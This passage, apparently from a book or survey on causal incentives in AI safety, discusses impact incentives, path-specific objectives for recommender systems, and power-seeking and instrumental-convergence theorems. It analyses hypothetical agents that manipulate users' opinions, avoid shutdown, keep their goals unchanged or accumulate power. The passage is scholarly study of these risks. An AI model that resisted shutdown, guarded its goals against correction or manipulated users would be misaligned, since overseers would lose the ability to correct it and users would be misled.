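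Carey's thesis, which appeared a few months later, described this work as a behavioural counterpart of the instrumental control incentive. He found that only a handful of projects had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments. He suggests this is partly because a designer has to know either the system's own causal model or how the relevant part of the world behaves without the system's influence. Even if a system has such a model, it may be stored across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it.

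## Influence that remains when the incentive is removed

Jones has no instrumental control incentive on the garden path and does not intend to muddy it, but his sprinkler still does, and a neighbour could slip on the mud. Carey therefore defines the impact incentive, which covers any change that comes with acting optimally, whether or not the agent gains from it.

### Distance from a baseline

The definition compares the agent with a baseline policy π′, such as doing nothing, and uses a distance δ between two values of a variable. An agent has an impact incentive on X relative to that baseline if there is a threshold c > 0 such that every optimal policy π satisfies

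E[δ(X under π, X under π′)] > c,

with the same noise terms under both policies.

The simplest example has three nodes and two arrows, D → U and D → B. A courier can walk across a flower bed (D = 1) or around it (D = 0). Crossing saves a minute, so U = D, and it tramples the flowers, so B = D. The only optimal policy is to cross. If the baseline is to walk around, crossing always leaves the flowers in a different state from the baseline, so the courier has an impact incentive on them. The courier has no instrumental control incentive on them, because crossing would save the same minute even if it left the flowers unharmed.

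The size of an impact depends on the baseline. Jones muddies the path on the 55% of days when the forecast is dry. If δ is 1 when the path's state differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise, his expected distance is 0.55 from a baseline of never running the sprinkler and 0.45 from one of always running it.

A graph with one decision admits an impact incentive on X exactly when the decision has a directed path to X and a directed path to some utility node. Unlike in the directed-path rule, X needn't be on the way to utility. Carey's proof is short:

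1. If the decision can't reach X, then X has the same value under every policy, so the distance is zero.
2. If the decision can't reach utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline itself, and the baseline is at distance zero from itself.
3. If the decision can reach both, the copying model works again, this time along both paths. The optimal policy always chooses 1, which changes X relative to a baseline that always chooses 0.

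Any variable that passes the directed-path rule also passes this one. In a particular model, though, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive without an impact incentive. The host with two equally good places for her party relied on her invitation, but all her policies were optimal, so whichever one we take as the baseline, at least one optimal policy doesn't depart from it.

### Scoring a decision without one of its effects

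Designers who don't want a system to use some variable as a means can change what they train it to maximise. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this approach for what they call delicate state, a part of the environment that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. They give five possible reasons for this difficulty. There may be no ethical ranking of the variable's possible values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The agent may be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces the reward. The law may forbid rewarding the agent for the variable, as with the price of an asset it trades. Or another part of the system may depend on the agent ignoring the variable, much as courts may expect judges to ignore the political consequences of a ruling.

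A path-specific objective scores each possible decision by the utility it would bring if the delicate variable Z had the value it would take under some default decision:

score of d = E[U(d, Z(default))].

This is a nested counterfactual like the one in the definition of the instrumental control incentive. In Pearl's terms, the agent maximises the direct effect of departing from the default and ignores the indirect effect through Z. In the graph of this objective, no directed path leads from the decision to Z, so the directed-path rule excludes an incentive on Z. The agent's decision may still change Z in the actual environment.

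An agent that acts repeatedly could also influence Z in a roundabout way, by first changing some other part of the environment. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also cut the arrows into the delicate state from the ordinary state, and fix the policy that the agent is expected to follow later. They offer three ways to fill in the missing values of Z:

- A fixed state keeps Z as it is now.
- A state baseline uses a forecast of how Z tends to develop by itself.
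- A policy baseline simulates how Z would develop if a trusted policy were in charge.

In every case, the value filled in must not depend on the agent's current decision, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

The first test is a small simulated world in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person as still blocking the short route, takes the long route and gets 1.

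The path-specific agent still observes where the person is and responds to it. When the researchers made it take a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way because the path was clear. With these random actions, its average reward was 1.43. The researchers also scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for barging, to represent what the designers really want. The ordinary agent then scored −1, the path-specific agent 1, and its error-prone version 0.9.

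### The recommender redesigned

The recommender that could win clicks by changing its users' opinions is a natural case for this treatment. In Carey's version, the redesigned system works as follows:

1. It estimates the user's opinions, and how clicks depend on the opinions and on the posts.
2. It works out what opinions the user would have after seeing inert posts, which change nobody's mind.
3. For each selection of posts it could show, it predicts how often a user with those opinions would click.
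4. It shows the selection with the most predicted clicks.

The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions affect only the actual clicks, which no longer count towards utility. The system keeps an instrumental control incentive on the hypothetical clicks, so it still has a reason to choose posts that the user will like.

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), an essay critical of this design, describes a case where the design helps. The following figures assume that a recommender lines up five posts and that a user leaves the site at the first post they don't click on. Users click on each post about cats with probability 0.5. They click on a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest.

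| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises actual clicks shows pandas. The redesigned system shows cats, because it gets no credit for the new fondness.

The right-hand column is hard to estimate because no user still has their original opinions after reading the first panda post. Carey and colleagues suggested training the click model on users who had each seen only one post, or assuming that posts don't affect one another. The same reader objects that the assumption is false in practice and that using one post per user leaves very little data. Opinions could also be inferred from gradual shifts in behaviour over long interactions. Carey says that Carroll and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works under one set of natural assumptions.

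### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objectives in a recommender simulation that Krueger and colleagues built in 2020. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users visit more often after clicking on an article, and they become more interested in the topics they see. A population of small neural networks learns to predict clicks, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks that happen to make their users more predictable. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They then changed the score used to select networks for copying, so that it used interests from one of the three baselines.

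Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts. The policy baseline, which simulated a recommender choosing at random, did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training time rose by less than 15%. But the drift didn't stop, because even a random recommender caused some of it: the simulated users liked whatever they saw a little more each time. An accurate recommender caused more drift because it showed users the same topics repeatedly.

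These results date from 2022 and come from a toy model. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, a later essay by some of the same researchers (Ward, Everitt and colleagues), still listed extending the method to several time steps and trying it in less artificial settings as future work.

### The sword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman argue that removing the incentive may not remove the manipulation. In their example, a mobile game makes money when players buy weapons, and a matchmaking system picks each new player's first opponent to maximise what the player will spend. Players who lose to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon may think the weapon decided the match and buy one. To remove the incentive to mislead players in this way, the designers could score the system on what players would buy if their ranking of the weapons had stayed the same.

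This works when there are two swords, a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive one, that the player initially knows are equally good. Losing to the flashy sword makes the player overrate it and buy it. With the original ranking, however, the player would buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so the system gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

In a variant of the example, a mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is as good as the longsword but takes different skills. Watching an opponent use a mace changes the player's ranking and also teaches the player how to fight with one. The longsword costs 5 and the mace 20.

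| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Equally good | 5 |
| Mace | Maces | Mace is better | 20 |
| Mace | Maces | Equally good | Never observed |

The redesigned score depends on the last row. If the system's model attributes the extra spending to the new ranking, it predicts 5, and the system has no reason to prefer the mace. If the model attributes the spending to the new skill, it predicts 20, and the system keeps matching players against maces. Both models fit all the data, because skill and ranking always change together. Even if the last row occurred occasionally, it might come from unusual players. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of all players on what the artist did.

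Better estimates wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose users in the earlier example clicked on a first panda post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. If their opinions stayed the same, five panda posts would get 1.38 clicks, more than the 0.97 for cats. The redesigned system would therefore show pandas and change people's opinions just as the old one did. Farquhar and colleagues raise a more worrying case, in which the content people currently find most interesting also radicalises them.

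In reply to the essay, one of Carey's co-authors agreed that a system may influence a variable as a side effect even when the variable has no control incentive. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than this reply suggested, because a system could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

### How much stability is enough

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a hammer. Carey likewise requires the variable to be robust to unintentional influence, and says it is still an open question when this holds for recommenders and the other systems he discusses.

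The condition excludes Armstrong and Gorman's example. A match chosen because it teaches players to use a mace also changes their ranking, so the ranking isn't stable and nobody should have expected the redesign to protect it. But this answer leaves designers with most of the original problem. If no choice of opponent could shift a ranking, it would be safe, but the old system couldn't have manipulated it either. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, anything manipulable is unstable under some possible behaviour, so stability is a matter of degree, and designers have to establish it by experiment.

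Which behaviour the designers test also matters. Suppose the game has 20 weapons and the designers check stability by choosing opponents at random, each with a different weapon. Only 5% of players meet the mace, so rankings hardly move on average. But a redesigned system that has learned to credit the mace's sales to skill will match every player against it. Random matching doesn't reproduce that repeated effect, so the designers would have to test with the redesigned system itself or something that behaves like it.

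Designers could also hold the player's skill at its original value. A reader of the essay proposes this, but points out that each variable held fixed leaves the system less able to increase sales. Designers who kept fixing more variables would do better to pick opponents at random.

Farquhar and colleagues think stability is most plausible for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. Their experiment doesn't test the second suggestion, because they assumed that users come to like what they see.

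### Penalties for impact

If the worry is that a variable will change at all, designers can subtract a penalty for its distance from a baseline:

U − λ × δ(X, baseline value of X),

where λ sets how heavily the distance counts. For whatever expected utility the resulting policy achieves, no other policy has a smaller expected distance, since otherwise the agent would have chosen that one. But the penalty is now part of the utility and depends on X, which creates a directed path from the decision through X. The agent therefore acquires a reason to control the very variable that the designers wanted to protect.

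Suppose a recommender can show one of three posts, and each user has a 30% chance of changing their opinions because of what they read elsewhere. An ordinary post doesn't affect that chance. A persuasive post always changes their opinions, and a counter-post always keeps them as they are. The penalty is 1 for each user whose opinions change.

| Post | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with original opinions | Chance that opinions change | Expected clicks minus penalty |
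|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Persuasive | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 | −0.30 |
| Counter-post | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

A system that maximises clicks shows the persuasive post. The path-specific objective, with opinions fixed at their original values, selects the ordinary post and does not counteract outside influences. With the penalty, the system gives up clicks to stop people from changing their minds. That may be welcome if they would otherwise be drawn into political extremism, but the calculation is the same if they would otherwise have taken up a harmless interest such as gardening.

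Measuring the distance user by user again requires knowing what each person would have thought under the baseline. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies instead, because an experiment with two groups of users can measure both distributions. But this comparison can miss large changes in individual users' opinions. For example, a recommender that converted every left-wing user to the right and an equal number of right-wing users to the left would leave the distribution unchanged and incur no penalty.

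Carey recommends a path-specific objective when designers are worried about deliberate manipulation but accept or even welcome other changes, such as users discovering new interests. He recommends a penalty when designers know how the variable ought to behave and want to prevent any departure from that, whatever the cause. For example, they might want a recommender to suppress posts by political campaigners who are trying to radicalise its users.

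Ward and colleagues add that path-specific objectives do not prevent echo chambers, which can form even when the system gains nothing from them. Designers could include an impact penalty to discourage echo chambers, but the penalty would depend on users' actual opinions, so the system would again have an incentive to control those opinions.

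## Control incentives and instrumental subgoals

All the examples so far specify the agent's goal, whether clicks, wet grass or an open lock. An older argument in AI safety tries to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Bostrom's list consists of survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A system built to make paperclips and one built to compute digits of π would both produce more if they kept running and had more computers. Bostrom concluded that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these instrumental goals, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

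Everitt and colleagues refer to Omohundro and Bostrom when they explain the name "instrumental control incentive". Carey says that the incentive corresponds to convergent instrumental goals, and that we might not want an AI system to have an instrumental control incentive on survival or computing power, for example. But the correspondence is incomplete. The definition captures what it means for something to be a means to an end, because it isolates the part of a decision's effect on utility that passes through one variable. However, it applies to one utility function at a time, while the convergence thesis concerns many. It also counts any change in expected utility, however small and in either direction. If one person in a shared hotel room wants to read and the other wants to sleep, both have an instrumental control incentive on the lamp, but that doesn't make switching it on a convergent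 goal.

### One variable between a decision and many goals

By the directed-path rule, an agent has no instrumental control incentive on X if no directed path runs from its decision through X to utility. This holds for any utility function with the same inputs, because the graph doesn't specify the function itself. Jones has no such incentive on the rain, whether he wants wet grass, dry grass or mushrooms. Even if a directed path does run from the decision through X to utility, the agent may have no incentive on X.

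X is a bottleneck if every directed path from the decision to utility passes through it. Suppose a robot decides tonight whether to charge its battery, which determines whether it runs tomorrow (X). Tomorrow it will fetch coffee, make paperclips or do whatever else serves its final goal. Tonight's decision affects utility only through X, so changing X alone has the same effect on utility as changing the decision, as with Jones's grass and water bill taken together. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on running tomorrow under every final goal for which tonight's decision changes its expected utility.

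This argument covers a wide range of goals but doesn't predict what the robot will do, because a robot that wants to be off tomorrow has the same incentive and would leave its battery flat. Bottlenecks are also rare outside simple graphs. If the robot cares about the cost of electricity, for example, a second path from the decision to utility bypasses X. The graph still admits the incentive for each final goal, but a model has it only if running tomorrow would affect that goal. A robot that only wants its owner to have coffee doesn't have this incentive if the owner would otherwise make the same coffee.

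Bostrom describes convergent goals as ones that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, but he doesn't specify what those chances are compared with. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), argues that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports a dangerous form of convergence. The definition of an instrumental control incentive specifies a comparison with the value X would have had under another available decision. If mains power kept the robot charged whatever it decided, the robot would still need to run tomorrow, but it would have no instrumental control incentive on doing so.

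### Three outcomes and six rankings

To infer a convergent goal from an incentive on X, we also have to count how many final goals favour each value of X. Suppose an agent will end up with outcome a, b or c. Its first decision sets R. If R = 1, all three outcomes stay available, and if R = 0, only a does. Its later choice is optimal, so we can treat it as a fixed function of R.

| Best outcome | Best first decision | Effect of switching R alone | Incentive on R |
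|---|---|---|---|
| a | Either | None, because the agent gets a anyway | No |
| b | Keep options open | The agent gets a instead of b | Yes |
| c | Keep options open | The agent gets a instead of c | Yes |

There are six ways to rank three outcomes without ties, and each outcome comes first in two of them. If the six rankings are equally likely, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on R with probability 2/3. With n outcomes, the probability is (n − 1)/n. Every agent with the incentive also prefers the same value, R = 1, so keeping options open is a convergent goal here, unlike switching on the lamp.

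Rankings don't measure how strong the incentive is, so suppose each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent locked into a gets 1/2 on average, while the best of three outcomes gives 3/4 on average. If R alone were switched to 0, agents that kept their options open would therefore lose an average of 1/4 in utility, counting those that lose nothing.

The agents agree about R only because they don't care how they reach an outcome. Suppose they also distinguish being locked into outcome a from choosing it later. They now have four things to rank, and being locked in comes first in a quarter of the rankings. Agents with those rankings choose R = 0 and would be worse off if R alone were 1. The instrumental control incentive on R is now more common, since every agent has it, but three quarters of them want R = 1 and one quarter want R = 0.

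### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) compares goals in this way for a much wider class of problems, modelled as Markov decision processes. In these, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and its action and chance determine the next state. Each state carries a reward, and the reward function represents the agent's final goal. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

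They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they take a distribution over reward functions, and for each reward function R they find V\*(s), the highest expected total of discounted rewards the agent could get from s onwards. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over reward functions. They subtract R(s), the reward at the current state, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

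If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward it finds there. In the three-outcome example, if the agent stays in its final outcome forever, its power is 3/4 after it keeps its options open and 1/2 after it locks in a. The difference of 1/4 equals the average loss from switching R alone. When a variable is a bottleneck, as R is here, a difference in power therefore measures the strength of the control incentive, averaged over goals.

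Power depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions, and a distribution that puts all the reward on a dead end would give the dead end the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for conclusions that don't rely on one distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. A comparison between two options holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many reassignments favour the first option as favour the second.

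### When most goals favour the larger set

Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward in the long run. Only the states such an agent keeps visiting matter to it, so the theorem compares sets of long-run behaviours, such as staying in one state forever or moving back and forth between two. It has two conditions:

- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. This means that exchanging certain pairs of states turns every behaviour in the smaller set into a behaviour in the larger set.
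- The behaviours in these two sets share no states with any other available behaviour that could be strictly best.

Under these conditions, ending up in the larger set rather than the smaller one is optimal for most reward functions. The reverse does not hold if the larger set also contains a behaviour that has no counterpart in the smaller set and could be strictly best.

We can see why by comparing {b, c} with {a} in the three-outcome example. Swapping the rewards of a and b pairs each reward function that makes a best with one that makes b best, so those that favour a can't be in the majority. The reward functions that make c best add to the number favouring {b, c}. When the three rewards differ, two thirds of their reassignments favour b or c, the same fraction as before.

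Turner and colleagues apply this result to shutdown. If a system can never leave the shutdown state, its only long-run behaviour after shutdown is to stay there. If there are at least two other states in which it could stay, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In *Pac-Man*, for instance, letting a nearby ghost catch the player leads to one final screen, while escaping leaves thousands of other end states reachable. Most reward functions defined on the game's states therefore favour escape, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

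The copying condition excludes cases with more possible outcomes but no more choice. Suppose R = 1 led to a fair coin toss between b and c, with no decision for the agent to make. Exchanging states can't turn a certainty of a into an equal chance of b or c, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the utilities are uniform and independent, half the agents prefer the coin toss and half prefer a, and the agent's power is 1/2 whether it gets a or the coin toss.

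Reversible actions make little difference to power. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. The theory is therefore most useful for analyzing actions that an agent can't undo.

### What the theorem adds to the causal account

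Turner and colleagues consider many goals at once, identify which option is best for most of them, and measure that option's average benefit. This provides much of what the instrumental control incentive lacks. But we can't infer from a result about most reward functions whether a system with a known reward function seeks power. *Pac-Man*'s scoring rule is known, so its designers could test directly for an instrumental control incentive on survival.

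The theorem also doesn't distinguish means from side effects. Suppose keeping options open always switches on a warning light that nobody cares about. Agents that end up with b or c will have switched on the light, but they have no instrumental control incentive on it. A causal graph shows that R is a means and the light is a side effect, while the theorem describes only where agents tend to end up.

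Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the agent observes its state fully and acts optimally, and that irregular randomness can make exact copies hard to find. They conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is not optimal for most reward functions. This is possible because power is an average over goals, so large gains under a few goals can outweigh small losses under many.

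The three-outcome example behaves the same way if keeping options open, by choosing R = 1, reduces the agent's utility by k. If the utilities are again uniform and independent, the agent does this only if the best outcome beats a by more than k, which has probability 2/3 − k + k³/3.

| Cost of keeping options open | Agents with the incentive on R | Agents that choose R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67%, and the rest are indifferent |
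| 0.1 | 67% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 21% |

At a cost of 0.2, keeping options open is still worthwhile on average, because the average gain is 0.25, but fewer than half of the agents do it. The instrumental control incentive stays at two thirds because changing R alone leaves out the cost, just as it left out Jones's water bill when rain was forecast.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

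The difference between the last two columns is the starting point for the most detailed critique of the convergence thesis, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow separates Bostrom's claim that resources, technology and so on would be valuable to an agent if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. The instrumental control incentive is closer to the first claim, but also requires that the agent's decision can influence the variable.

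Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls power useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Gallow replies that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then it is always worth having, but so are free birthday candles. We wouldn't predict that future machines will collect candles just because free ones are worth having.

To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we don't know. He assigns a random number to each way the world could turn out, representing how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. He then asks what Sia would choose if she maximised expected utility.

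In a single decision between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one is "acquire resources" and the other is "do nothing". This is consistent with the three-outcome example, where most agents kept their options open, because the agent there has four plans, of which three begin by keeping options open (R = 1) and one begins with R = 0. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but the best of all four is more likely to be one that begins with R = 1.

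Gallow does find some biases in Sia's choices, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility averages over them and tends to be middling, whereas an act whose result is certain is more likely to be very good or very bad. The best act is therefore more likely to have a predictable result. In his example with three acts, the most predictable has about a 38% chance of being chosen, and the other two have about 33% and 29%. He doubts that this bias favours the items on Bostrom's list, since the consequences of new technology or greater intelligence are hard to predict.

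Another bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next. She will probably wait on the first day, because she would take the first prize only if it were better than all the others. But this bias can favour risking death over certain survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can end the game and be sure to survive, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If she commits to a plan in advance, she is much more likely to play, because most plans begin with playing.

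Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. Even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, that wouldn't make extermination the default outcome that Bostrom feared.

How much this undermines the thesis depends on whether random desires are a good model of ignorance about goals. Suppose an agent can produce one of several goods and can double its output from 10 units to 20 without giving anything up. Every agent that wants as much as possible of some good will double its output. But if we independently draw a random value for each quantity of each good, 20 paperclips are as likely to be worse than 10 as better, and only half the agents will. Gallow's assumptions give no extra weight to goals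 of having as much as possible of something, for which resources are most obviously useful. He grants the random model for the sake of argument and says that empirical work on the desires AI systems are likely to have would be more informative.

### Keeping the same goals

Gallow thinks keeping one's desires unchanged is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a, just as R = 0 locked in a. If she currently cares only about whether she gets a or b, she never loses by keeping her desires, and she gains if she prefers b. If she may also care about the change itself, there are three results to compare: a after changing, a after not changing, and b after not changing. She changes her desires only if the first is best. If the three values come from the same distribution, the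 probability of this is 1/3, the same as the probability that a is best in the three-outcome example.

There are exceptions. Imagine that Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one restores her original desire. She has to change her desires to get what she wants now.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to be rational about means, because it no longer has the goal those means would have served. In a causal influence diagram, we would represent the agent's future desires as a variable between its first decision and its later choices, while the utility node would still represent its present desires. If different future desires would lead to choices that are worse by its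 present standards, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on its future desires. The definition of an optimal policy therefore includes the disputed assumption that an agent judges its whole future by the goals it has now.

### Comparing options without knowing the goal

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal. The existing theorems assume rewards that add up over time, and some assume a particular kind of environment. For instance, a theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares concerns an agent that divides resources between separate regions.

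Tarsney works instead with finite decision trees and any utility function over their final outcomes. He draws the utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no range of utility functions ruled out. The agent values each branch of the tree by the best gamble over outcomes available there. If one branch offers every gamble that another offers, and more, the other branch cannot be better under any utility function. Keeping options open in the three-outcome example has this advantage when the agent gives up nothing to do so.

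He proposes several definitions of power and finds that each makes power a convergent instrumental goal to some degree. But he proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. For example, half of the utility functions favour getting a for certain and half favour a coin toss between b and c, so we can't predict the agent's choice without knowing more about what it wants. Many choices about money or influence may be similarly hard to predict, because they make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder.

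Instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent can get absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that guarantees any outcome the agent likes is at least as good as every alternative, whatever its goal. Suppose an agent's utilities for a thousand outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One option brings about the agent's chosen outcome with probability 0.99 and the worst outcome otherwise. About 99% of such agents would prefer this option to getting a particular outcome for certain. Convergence is therefore most predictive in the situations that worry people most, though we still need a separate argument that AI systems will face them. Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he doubts the argument that every highly optimised system must do so.

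### How far an agent would go

An agent could pursue power without pursuing very much of it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that certain things would help most agents, that most agents would pursue them, and that most agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, and he thinks neither informal arguments nor Turner and colleagues' theorem establishes it.

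He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Suppose the stolen money would be worth 10 to him and the harm −100. He doesn't rob the bank, but he has an instrumental control incentive on his bank balance, because his utility would rise by 10 if the balance alone were what it would be after a robbery. Agents with almost any final goal could have such an incentive without robbery being common. To predict whether an agent would rob the bank, we need to know how much the harm matters to it.

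Reassigning rewards doesn't provide this information. It moves the −100 from robbery to other states, so an agent that consistently dislikes harming people is only one case among many. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random, but suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking.

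Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the point about degree in a reply to critics of their work on AI risk. They compare AI systems to nation-states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. They say the exact force of convergence arguments "remains under investigation".

The opposite worry is that an AI system's objective might give no weight to the harm. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad answers that a system this capable would understand what people meant by the instruction. When he put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused to consider infecting anyone and gave moral reasons. But a system's answer in a conversation is weak evidence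 of what it would do when pursuing a goal.

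## From optimal policies to trained systems

An instrumental control incentive describes the optimal policies for a stated utility. But developers train AI systems, and training may produce a policy that isn't optimal for that utility. Carey's thesis is purely theoretical, so evidence on how well the definitions predict what trained systems do has to come from other work.

Consider again the recommender that could win clicks by changing its users' opinions. To predict from the diagram that a trained recommender will do this, we normally assume that:

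- it pursues the utility in the diagram, which here is clicks;
- it is capable enough to find posts that change opinions in the right direction;
- it represents, in some form, that opinions affect clicks.

Any of these can fail. For example, the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin in front of it wasn't pursuing the goal its training appeared to reward.

### A second layer of training

Designers can try to remove an incentive by training a system only on the immediate results of each action. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that a second layer of training can bring the incentive back. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner wouldn't pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience.

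In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 a round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. But the learning algorithm optimizes only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect. The directed-path rule gives the same result. The current move affects the next round, but no directed path leads from the next round to the current reward, so the agent has no control incentive on the next round.

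With ordinary training, the agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The game and each learner's objective stayed the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent.

The researchers suspected two causes of the cooperation and tested them separately. The first is that the outer loop, which selects which learners to copy, can favour learners that do well over several rounds. When they used a different outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. The second is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards when the outer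 loop compares them. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning even without an outer loop. Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only because the researchers had chosen starting conditions that allowed this.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to another copy of the game after every round. Cooperation still improves the next round, but a different learner gets the benefit. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with replacements after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

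They also ran the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives, with 20 trials using population-based training and 20 without it. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. This could be only because better recommenders have more influence. But among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those from population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Less accurate recommenders caused less change.

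Context swapping didn't help here because the copies of the simulation diverged, so the best recommendations in one copy could be wrong in another. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives were more effective.

To predict what the learners would do in either experiment, a modeller would have needed to include in the diagram the rewards that determined which learners the outer loop copied. A diagram of only the learner's own objective would not have shown the problem.

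### How well a goal predicts behaviour

One way to check whether a trained system pursues a given utility is to see how well that utility predicts its choices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision, they imagine an imperfect optimiser that chooses each option d with probability proportional to

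exp(β × E[U | d, observations]).

If β is 0, the optimiser chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. MEG uses the β that best predicts the system's actual choices. It is the average log probability that the optimiser assigns to those choices at that β, minus the average log probability under random choice.

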